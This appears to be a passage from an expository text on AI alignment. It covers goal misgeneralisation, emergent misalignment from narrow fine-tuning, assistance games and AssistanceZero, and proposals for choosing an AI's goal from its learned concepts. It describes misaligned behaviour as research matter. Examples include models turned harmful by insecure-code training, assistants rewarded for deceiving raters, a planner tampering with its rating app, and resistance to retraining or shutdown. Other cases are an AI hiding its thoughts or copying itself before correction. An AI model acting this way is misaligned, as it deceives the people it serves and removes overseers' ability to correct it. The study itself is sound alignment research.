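Even a perfectly accurate reward can select the wrong concept. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with agents that learned simple video games from screen pixels. In one game, CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for.

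In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from what this kind of network learns most easily. Another agent received rewards for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it didn't need most of the extra ones.

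The CoinRun agent had one learned part that scored states and another that chose actions, and they misgeneralised differently. The scores were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Putting the right concept into a robot's value function may therefore not be enough if the part that chooses actions has learned something else.

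These agents show that a system can learn an unintended concept when that concept fits the examples as well as the intended one and is easier to learn. But they started without any knowledge of coins or mazes, so they can't show what a pretrained system would do. A pretrained system may find "coin" easier to learn than "right-hand end", and Wentworth hopes the same will happen with human values.

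Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' choice of goal. This worked because the reward was still correct on levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end. When people supply the labels, varied examples will also rule out a crude alternative to the intended concept, such as tidiness. But on examples where human values and the raters' habits would lead to different labels, the raters label according to their habits, so adding more of those examples would make matters worse.

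Training that maximises average reward can also neglect rare levels. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training to make the largest regret as small as possible rules out goal misgeneralisation, as the paper formalises it, whereas approximately maximising average reward doesn't. Existing regret-based methods were more robust in simple grid worlds, although they didn't always minimise the largest regret. They still need a reward that is correct in the rare levels.

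### Narrow examples with broad effects

Stronger evidence that examples can select a concept a model already has comes from a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly. It did so in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

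The broad change suggests that the examples picked out something more like "an assistant who means harm" than "write insecure code". The narrower concept would have explained the examples perfectly, but the broader one also fits them and affects answers on every subject. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, where showing it is harmless, the effect largely disappeared.

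Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They also got it from reinforcement learning, where the model saw no examples of bad advice but received a higher score for giving it. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so they concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

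Nadaf looked for such a concept in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it. In each contrast pair, the model read the same answer twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. The differences in activations were similar across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while removing the directions of these differences from its activations, and broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to none. Removing random directions instead left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

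The reader who raised the objection about what people say also suggested a similar method to Wentworth. Designers could temporarily remove the concepts of what people say about values, so that the ratings would have to pick out the concept of values itself. In Nadaf's experiment, however, removing the persona also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice. The model did not learn the lesson through some other concept instead, although the measures of narrow and broad misbehaviour were not independent.

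Two other results fit the idea that a model's existing concepts make some lessons easier to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict a model's alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from its activations before the fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that, in artificial tasks, misalignment trained in one subject spread more to others when the model had already learned the task well.

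But examples that contain a concept don't always pick it out. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced persona features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. This may be because the answers train the model to speak as a villain, while a story only describes one. Nadaf's own fine-tuned models also did not reproduce the contrast with the security course. They gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

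Other explanations don't involve selecting a concept. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) points out that a model that drifts back towards its state before alignment training could behave just like one in which training strengthened a persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different personas distinct.

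The effect also varies widely between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 data sets and measured the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because the fine-tuning reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misalignment, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Examples therefore seem to select different mixtures of bad behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a single concept of malice. Domingues and colleagues consider it an open question why the effect is so broad, because each explanation rests on different models, data and training.

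The robot's designers would like examples to have an equally broad effect for good. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, though they may only have restored a character that the model's earlier training had established. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid recovery that depended largely on the length of the answers. A model trained on risky financial advice recovered after 40 examples of safe advice, and then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again.

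In these experiments, the examples mostly changed what kind of adviser the model acted as. A robot that learned to act as a considerate helper would still need to use its model of the father to work out whether he wants a handrail.

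## Giving the planner a score to plan by

Once designers have found a good concept of what the father wants, they have to connect it to the planner's score. They must decide what the robot scores, when it computes the score, and how it uses the model of the father to do so.

### One planning cycle

Suppose the robot now has a learned scorer, which reads a description of an outcome and estimates how well it gives the father what he wants. The planner proposes three plans: tidying the cushions, fixing a handrail to the left-hand wall of the stairs, or fixing one to the right-hand wall. The world model then predicts the results. It gives the left-hand wall an 80% chance of holding the screws and the right-hand wall a 60% chance. The scorer gives 8 to a firm rail, −2 to crumbled plaster and no rail, and 1 to tidy cushions. The two handrail plans are therefore worth

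$$\text{left} = 0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times (-2) = 6.0, \qquad \text{right} = 0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times (-2) = 4.0$$

The planner chooses the left-hand wall, but the robot carries out only the first step, tapping the wall. It sounds hollow, so the world model lowers its estimate of the chance of success to 30%. That makes the plan worth 1.0, and in the next cycle the planner switches to the right-hand wall.

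Repeating the cycle lets the robot correct a bad prediction before it drills any holes, but it doesn't correct a bad score. The robot can tap the wall to check whether the screws will hold, but tapping can't show whether a firm rail deserves an 8. The score matters even more in long plans, because a planner can't follow every plan to its end. It usually predicts a few steps and uses the value function to estimate how good the rest will be.

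### Outcomes, plans and approval

The scorer in this example rates predicted outcomes. It could instead rate the plan itself, or predict the approval that people will give later.

Suppose the robot could get the father to accept a rail by telling him, falsely, that his doctor had ordered it. A scorer given only the outcome, a father with a firm rail, gives it an 8. A scorer given only the plan can mark it down for the lie, but has to predict the consequences itself. It might give a high score to varnishing the stairs because it fails to predict that they would become slippery, which the world model would have predicted. Designers can give the scorer both the plan and the predicted outcome, although it then has a harder judgement to learn.

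If the score is predicted approval, the planner looks for the plan that will earn the best rating from the daughter on Sunday. A new rail would probably please her. But if the plaster crumbles, hanging a picture over the hole would please her about as much as repairing it and take less work. Anything that raises her rating improves a plan's score, including hiding something from her.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chat assistants with a reward model, has a related weakness. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that an assistant can fool people into rating unhelpful actions highly, so RLHF can reward deception. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, add that approving outputs individually tends to neglect their later effects. An assistant trained this way doesn't necessarily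 plan for ratings, but its training reinforces whatever habits led to high ratings.

### Present scores and future ratings

Suppose the daughter rates the robot from 0 to 10 through an app, and the robot could alter the app so that it always sends a 10. A planner can rank plans by its present score or by the ratings it expects to receive:

$$\text{present score: } \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\text{now}}(s') \qquad\qquad \text{future ratings: } \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s')$$

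Here *V*ₙₒw is the scorer at the time the robot chooses, and *r(s′)* is the rating that will arrive in outcome *s′*. If the robot alters the app and leaves the stairs bare, *V*ₙₒw scores the outcome 0, so the robot chooses the right-hand rail, which scores 4. A planner that maximises future ratings would alter the app, because it predicts a rating of 10 for that and perhaps 7 for fitting the rail.

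Replacing the scorer with one that gives every outcome 1,000 wouldn't raise the plan's score either, because the robot evaluates that plan with its present scorer, and the father would still have no rail. Similarly, persuading the daughter to care only about cushions could raise her future ratings, but it wouldn't raise the score the present scorer gives the plan.

This protection depends on what *V*ₙₒw represents. If it scores the predicted camera picture instead of the house, a fake picture of a rail will earn an 8, as with the diamond in the vault. Reinforcement learning also commonly trains a value function to predict future reward. If *V*ₙₒw is trained this way on the daughter's ratings, it forecasts ratings and may give the altered app a high score, even though the robot computes it in the present.

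A planner that uses its present score also has a reason to resist correction, because it judges a change of goal by the goal it already has. For example, the daughter may want to retrain a scorer that gives too little weight to the father's pride. Retraining would make the robot more reluctant to fit a rail against his wishes. The present scorer counts that reluctance as a loss, so preventing the retraining gets a higher score.

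### Why designers can't hand over a finished score

Resistance to correction would do little harm if designers could supply a complete and correct score at the start. Steiner once hoped for something like this. He thought of learning values as extracting a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and plugging it into an AI that planned separately. He later came to think this was the wrong goal.

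One obstacle is the size of the utility function. People often care about how long things last and how they change, so the function would have to cover whole histories of the world. The father, for example, wants to go on living at home and to get used to a rail gradually, and a description of the house at one moment doesn't show whether he has. Even if 20 yes-or-no facts were enough to describe the house, it could be in about a million states (2²⁰), and there would be about 10⁶⁰ possible histories of ten moments (2²⁰⁰). Steiner allows that an AI with a complete understanding of people might derive such a function, but he thinks it would be too large to construct or use in practice.

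A usable version would have to be compressed using the concepts people apply to their own lives. Those concepts are part of the human model, so the planner would have to keep using that model while planning. If training adjusted the whole system at once, the planner and the model would also adapt to each other, and neither might make sense alone. Steiner adds that talking to people could change how the AI treats its evidence about values, or even how it makes decisions. He concludes that the whole AI is the "human values" object, so designers shouldn't look for a separate one.

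The argument about size rules out a table prepared in advance, but not a learned scorer, which computes a score for each outcome the planner proposes, much as a calculator adds two numbers without storing every possible sum. Steiner's claim that the planner must keep consulting the human model is more a description of this design than an objection to it.

His other points still apply. The scorer needs the relevant history, so a planner that passes it only the final state of the house will lose all information about duration. Training the planner and scorer together could also teach the scorer to favour plans that are easy for the planner. Designers can prevent this by holding the scorer fixed while the planner learns, but the scorer may then misread concepts that the planner acquires later. The cycle also has no step that revises the method for deciding what counts as a want, so consulting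 the same scorer more often won't help if the father wants the robot to go by his considered opinion instead of his first reaction.

### Games in which only the person knows the goal

Designers can also leave the score unspecified and have the robot fill it in as it learns about the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. A robot that watches someone drink coffee every morning may infer that coffee is rewarding. Its goal should then be for the person to have what they find rewarding, whatever that turns out to be, rather than to get coffee for itself.

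They defined what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, *R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)*, where *aᴴ* and *aᴿ* are their actions and *θ* describes what the person wants. The person knows *θ*. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible *θ*, and both players know these probabilities. The best pair of policies, *πᴴ* for the person and *πᴿ* for the robot, maximises the expected total reward:

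$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If *b(θ)* is the robot's current belief about what the person wants, a robot that looks only one step ahead picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, R(s'; \theta)$$

The tidying robot's value function stayed the same no matter how much it learned about the father. In this formula, learning about him changes *b*, which can change the plan. A correction from the daughter is evidence about *θ*, so the robot has a reason to accept it.

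The shared reward also encourages the person to teach the robot what she wants, even when that means doing her own part of the task less efficiently. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, then a robot makes many more. Paperclips are worth *θ* each and staples 1 − *θ*. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and it starts with every *θ* from 0 to 1 equally likely. If *θ* is 0.51, the person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed she was working as if alone would then make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

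Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that each of these games reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one decision-maker who can't see everything that matters. The hidden part includes *θ*, and the robot's belief about *θ* captures all it needs from the past. Even so, the calculation was still too large for most practical problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced it by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the person acts rationally.

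The definition also assumes that the person knows *θ* and that it never changes. The father says he manages perfectly well, but he might think differently after a stumble. The game still has the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because the robot needs a model of how wants lead to behaviour to update *b*. If that model is badly wrong, watching the father longer would make the robot more confident of the wrong answer.

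### Discarding, leaving or asking

While getting the house ready, the robot finds a pile of old papers, and it is 70% sure that the father doesn't want them. Discarding unwanted papers is worth +10, discarding wanted ones −20 and leaving them 0. Asking him costs 1, for the interruption. If he answers truthfully, the robot discards the papers when he doesn't want them and leaves them when he does:

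$$\text{discard now} = 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-20) = 1$$

$$\text{ask first} = 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 - 1 = 6$$

The answer is worth 6 before subtracting the penalty for asking, because it removes a 30% chance of losing 20. If the robot is *p* sure that he doesn't want the papers, discarding them is worth 30*p* − 20 and asking is worth 10*p* − 1, so asking is best when *p* is between 10% and 95%. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking is still worth 4.7 when *p* is 70%. But a robot that is 97% sure discards the papers without asking, even if its confidence is unjustified.

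*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into assistants that use language models. Its method, REVOIR, has a model write several guesses about what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, it simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and estimates how good the best action would then be. The assistant asks only if this estimate, minus a penalty for the question and answer, exceeds the value of acting at once. A language model produces the scores by rating each action against each guess, so REVOIR is a working example of a planner that repeatedly uses a learned scorer.

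REVOIR was tested on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences about milk or the order of serving. It satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than a system that always asked.

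In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, while the other methods asked more often. Ordinary reasoning models did not reliably weigh the value of a question. Above low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification and seemed to use the extra effort to improve its answer. Language models played the users in these tests. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it could miss a question that is useful only because of the question it leads to.

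### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues used a simplified version of the building game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person and the assistant both gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

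AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a system that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. To do that, it has to know the result and reward of each move. The assistant knows neither, because the result depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the hidden house. So AssistanceZero trains one neural network with four outputs:

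- the assistant actions worth trying
- the total reward to expect from the current position
- the probability of each block type at each place in the finished house
- the person's probable next action

In each simulation, the search picks an assistant action that has done well so far or that it has rarely tried. It samples a human action from the network's prediction, works out the new state and estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses:

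$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

where *h* is the history so far and *h′* includes the new actions. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates the reward still to come, and the search uses this to update the value of every action that led there. After many simulations, the assistant favours the action the search has tried most often. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices, the rewards, the real house and the person's real actions.

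For example, if the network is 80% sure that a place should hold a plank, putting one there has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Considering only the immediate reward, the assistant should act whenever it is more than 50% sure. With the old papers, where a mistake loses twice as much reward as a success gains, it would need to be more than 67% sure to prefer discarding them to leaving them.

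The assistant also needs to train with a realistic simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders. Those trained only to maximise reward predicted real people's actions poorly and built much faster than people do, while those trained to imitate people predicted well but built too slowly. The best training partner combined imitation with tree search, using 18 recorded sessions by five people. Building alone, it finished 75% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

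The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two simpler assistants. One learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the plan, much as an autocomplete tool predicts code. The other had further training to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
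| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a separate comparison, the best assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method without tree search, built 7.2% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27.0%. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO struggled because it had to use the same noisy reward to learn both how to predict the goal and how to act on that prediction. This suggests that separating prediction from action is practical, despite Steiner's doubts about clean boundaries. However, AssistanceZero's four outputs still share most of one network.

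To help PPO, they tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The reward would give it a reason to do this even though it would still know what house the person wanted.

Sixteen people then built the same house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant, and with an expert human assistant. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others like them.

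These results are good evidence that an assistant can plan well for a goal it has to infer, but the game makes inference unusually easy. The researchers knew the formula for the reward, and the network trained on the true plan of every practice house, whereas nobody has a set of correct answers for what people want from their lives. The assistant also couldn't ask questions, so the experiment didn't test when asking is worthwhile. The experiment didn't include a full RLHF system either, because people in RLHF usually compare single responses, and they can't easily judge a single move in the game.

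Switching off the search after training made no difference to AssistanceZero's performance, because the network had learned to choose good actions directly. An assistant like this can act without computing the score that shaped its training, so in new situations it may not choose the actions that score best, as happened with the CoinRun agent.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the actions and a hidden description of the user's task as the goal. A second model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task, so fooling the user would not raise the assistant's score. The judge could still make mistakes, and a planner that searches hard enough may find them.

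### A robot too sure of the goal

A correction helps only if the robot can learn enough from it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a block-building game with two possible shapes. The first needs a block at the side next. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person acts as if alone and chooses evenly between equally good moves. A block at the side therefore has probability 1 if the person wants the first shape and ½ if she wants the second. If the robot gave the first shape probability *b* beforehand, it now gives it

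$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If *b* was 0.25, it rises only to 0.4. The robot still favours the second shape, so it puts a block on top and completes the wrong structure. If the person puts a block on top herself, the robot adds one at the side, with the same result. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the second shape, she can't stop it from building that shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that she can't correct it in time. This happens because the robot's model of her makes her actions too weak as evidence, not because the robot is resisting her.

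To fix this, they have the robot assume that she chooses moves partly to inform it. If she wanted the second shape, she could show that by putting a block on top, so when she puts one at the side, the robot infers that she wants the first. They prove that for a certain class of games the robot can then identify the goal in one step, and its calculation stays manageable. Other researchers have worried that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it will at least respond more to what people do, though they tested it only in this simple game.

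*MindZero* (2026), which presents a method for inferring people's goals as they act, notes that waiting for more evidence also limits how much an assistant can help, while early mistakes can incur large penalties. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated interactions between a person and an assistant in which only the person can see the state of the world. It presents efficient algorithms that approach at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the reward that the best joint policies would earn, and proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

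Another approach avoids inferring the goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and Tuyls (2025) train a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment, meaning the user's ability to bring about the changes they want. The assistant learns to leave important decisions to the user. It raised simulated programmers' success on hard problems by an average of 192% over a model trained on examples. This approach makes sense when the user can do the rest of the work, but it may not satisfy someone who wants a job done for them, such as having a handrail fitted by Friday.

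### What a request reveals about the user's beliefs

Even a clear request may leave out something the person wants, because what people ask for depends on what they believe about the machine. The daughter might ask only for tidying because she doesn't know that the robot can drill. The standard assistance game cannot represent this mistake, since both players know what the robot can do.

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a user who asks a robot for a cup of tea. She expects it to climb a ladder to get the good tea leaves, so she doesn't think to mention quality. But the robot can't climb ladders. Using the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard is its quickest way to make tea, and would fulfil her request but disappoint her.

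Their method starts with the plan that she thinks the robot will follow. The robot simulates this plan using her beliefs about the robot to find the result she expects. In that result, the tea is made from good leaves, and the ladder has been moved and used. Her real goal must be one or more of these facts. If the robot could achieve them all, it would do so without asking her anything. Since it can't use the ladder, it asks which facts matter, starting with the questions whose answers it estimates will help most. Once it learns that she doesn't care about the ladder, it can look for another way to reach the good leaves. Across ten runs of this example, it asked 4.2 questions on average.

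Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried the method on 25 standard planning problems, after removing one item from each stated goal and altering the simulated user's beliefs about the robot. In 13 of them, the robot found a plan that was certain to satisfy the full goal without asking any questions. In the hardest, it asked about 29 questions out of a possible 55. The simulated users always answered correctly, and the robot knew exactly what they believed about it. A household robot would have to infer from the daughter's words both what she wants for her father and what she thinks the robot can do. If she never mentions a handrail, she may not want one, or she may think the robot can't install it.

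## Making the concept what the system acts for

AssistanceZero's designers decided before training where the score would enter its planning. Many systems acquire their goals during training, and nothing inside them is labelled as the goal. If a robot's network has learned from reward to keep houses tidy, some pattern in its weights makes it favour tidy rooms, but no engineer wrote that pattern or knows where it is. The robot's designers therefore have no obvious place to put a scorer for what the father wants.

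The designers could keep rewarding the robot for better behaviour and hope that a better goal forms. That is risky, because the CoinRun agent's reward was accurate throughout training and the agent still learned to run to the end of the level. The alignment researcher Seth Herd instead favours letting the system learn about the world by any method that works, then having the designers choose one of its concepts as its goal. Herd compares this to teaching an alien what "kindness" means. If the alien only sees examples, it may learn the idea of charity instead, but a teacher who can also read its mind can say "that!" when it thinks of kindness.

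Herd also argues that learning from prediction produces better material for goals than learning from reward does. A system that predicts the next moment of a video can learn from every detail it got wrong, while a reward gives it a single number for how well things went. In 2024, he grouped three proposals for choosing a goal from what a system has already learned. One edits the system's value function, one changes the input to an internal search, and one writes the goal into the instructions of a language-model agent.

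### A high valence for one concept

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain algorithms at Astera, designed the value-function proposal for a kind of AI, not yet built, that would learn during its lifetime roughly as a human brain does. One part would produce thoughts, including ideas for plans, and another would give each thought a valence, a score for how appealing it is. Such an AI would be a model-based reinforcement learner, which plans with a world model and learns its value function from reward.

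Byrnes starts with a person who hears his hero say that the moon is wonderful. The person becomes a moon enthusiast, collects moon-themed cards, volunteers for a lunar mission and would be horrified by a plan to blow the moon up. People attach value to concepts like this all the time, even though calling the moon good makes little sense. The moon is neither an action to take nor a state to bring about. Byrnes thinks the ability to value such concepts is built into the brain's learning algorithm.

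Designers could use the same ability to make an AI value human flourishing. The AI first learns the concept from human language, as it must to understand people who use the phrase. The designers find the activations that represent the concept and check that they are the right ones. They then edit the value function to give those activations a very high valence, and perhaps set the valence of everything else to zero. The AI then judges its plans by how strongly they activate the concept.

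Byrnes suggests a simple model in which the valence of a thought is a weighted average of the valences of its parts:

$$V(\text{thought}) = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here *vᵢ* is the valence of concept *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight in the thought. Suppose, for illustration, that flourishing has a valence of 10 and every other concept has 0. When the AI considers funding a clinic, much of the thought is about rent, nurses and paperwork, so flourishing has a weight of 0.3 and the plan scores 0.3 × 10 = 3. The thought of watching a film about people flourishing gives the concept a weight of 0.5 and scores 5, so the AI watches the film.

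The weight measures how prominent flourishing is in the thought, not how much flourishing the plan would cause, so funding a hundred clinics might score no higher than funding one. If the AI's concept covered only real people, the film might have a weight of 0.05 and score 0.5, and the AI would no longer choose it. Byrnes considers it particularly important that the AI treats the world as real and videos as not, and he says this might require some training in a robot body.

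The simple average also scores destructive plans wrongly, since a plan to blow up the moon is very much about the moon. Byrnes is unsure of the details, but he thinks such a thought gets a negative valence because it has two steps, with the moon present in the first and absent in the second. In the illustration, demolishing the clinic would take the score from 3 to 0, a change of −3.

Setting everything else to zero also removes any negative valence that harmful methods might have had. Lying to the father would have a valence of 0, so it would lower a plan's score only if the AI associated lying with a lack of flourishing.

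### Habits, timing and sincerity

An AI that values only flourishing might forget to recharge its batteries. Byrnes replies that an AI with perfect foresight would recharge them because it would see that this leads to flourishing, but a real AI probably can't work out every chore this way, so it needs to value useful steps directly. He thinks the brain does this by letting anything that repeatedly helps to achieve a valued thing pick up some of that thing's valence. Designers could therefore let the AI's old valences fade gradually while it builds new ones from flourishing.

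The AI would then value both flourishing and a range of useful habits, and nothing in its code would mark the habits as mere means. It might reflect on what it cares about and choose the habits over flourishing. Byrnes hopes that it will choose flourishing, because a habit gets less valence than the thing it serves.

In the additive model, that may not be enough. Suppose recharging picks up 80% of the valence of flourishing, giving it a valence of 8. A thought that is almost entirely about recharging, with a weight of 0.9, then scores 7.2, while funding the clinic still scores 3. The concept with the highest valence therefore doesn't always produce the plan with the highest score. Byrnes mainly hopes that the AI's liking for flourishing won't be crushed entirely, which is a weaker claim than that flourishing will always win.

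The designers also have to make the edit after the AI has a concept of flourishing to value, but before it can copy itself elsewhere or disguise its thoughts. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between these two points, and suggests confining the AI or having it begin by only watching and predicting. Herd is more confident that developers could stop in time, because deep networks have learned in relatively predictable ways so far.

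Designers might prefer an AI that values being helpful and open to correction, since they could then fix their mistakes later. Byrnes thinks this concept would be harder to locate than human flourishing. Designers can record an AI's activations while it watches other people flourish. But "I am being helpful" is about the AI itself, so unless they have very good tools for reading the network, they have to record its activations while it is being sincerely helpful. To do that, they would first need to know its motive, which its behavior may not reveal. A robot would look the same whether it fetched the father's slippers to make him comfortable or to avoid being switched off.

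Byrnes also avoids very abstract targets such as coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He can't picture a world that satisfied it, and thinking of it mostly brings to mind philosophical writing. An AI that judged plans by their resemblance to the concept might have the same trouble. This is a drawback if the designers want the robot to go by the father's considered opinion of the handrail.

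He called the plan "mediocre" and said he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

### From valences to social drives

Byrnes's *My AGI safety research* (December 2025) compared this plan with another, which is to change the reward function, the code programmers write to shape an AI's desires as it learns. Byrnes wanted to base the reward function on human social instincts, since at least a few people turn out wise and kind. He thought both plans had severe and possibly unsolvable problems.

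His main worry about editing valences was that the AI keeps learning, so its concept of flourishing may change after the edit. The AI's motives would also be unlike those of any agent that has ever existed. His worry about the reward plan was that social instincts might work well only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives among others of similar power. He had come to see the two plans as points on a spectrum and added that "the whole spectrum stinks".

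By July 2026, Byrnes was much more pessimistic about editing valences than about social instincts. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two drives. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when a friend feels good. Approval Reward makes a person feel good when a friend thinks well of them, and it develops into pride and a self-image. He expects that sympathy alone would lead a powerful AI to maximise pleasure, for example by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval would push against this by making the AI care about social norms and people's preferences.

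But an AI that wants approval may learn to seem honest instead of being honest, because both earn the same reaction. Byrnes therefore looks at two ways people come to take pride in something. A man may become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loved wine first and then came to admire people who share his enthusiasm. Byrnes prefers the second route for AI. An AI that disliked being confused and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in being truthful, even when the truth was unwelcome. He proposes having this AI study the dangers of advanced AI and explain the options to people. He expects this plan to fail too, but likes it better than the alternatives he can think of.

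The designers would still have to find concepts inside the AI. Sympathy and approval both depend on detecting what a person feels. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch people, then finding and labelling the concepts of emotion it forms. Designers who can't tell the father's relief from his politeness would have trouble with either plan.

### Redirecting a search

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a method called retargeting the search, which needs no value function. It applies to a network that has learned a general method of searching for ways to achieve goals. This search takes a goal as its input, much as a route planner takes a destination. The designers identify the search process and the concept they want the system to serve, then rewire the search so that the concept becomes its input. The robot would then use the skill that got the cushions tidy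 to work out how to fit a handrail.

If this worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, in which training a system on one objective produces a system that pursues another. The designers would set the goal themselves instead of relying on reward to produce it.

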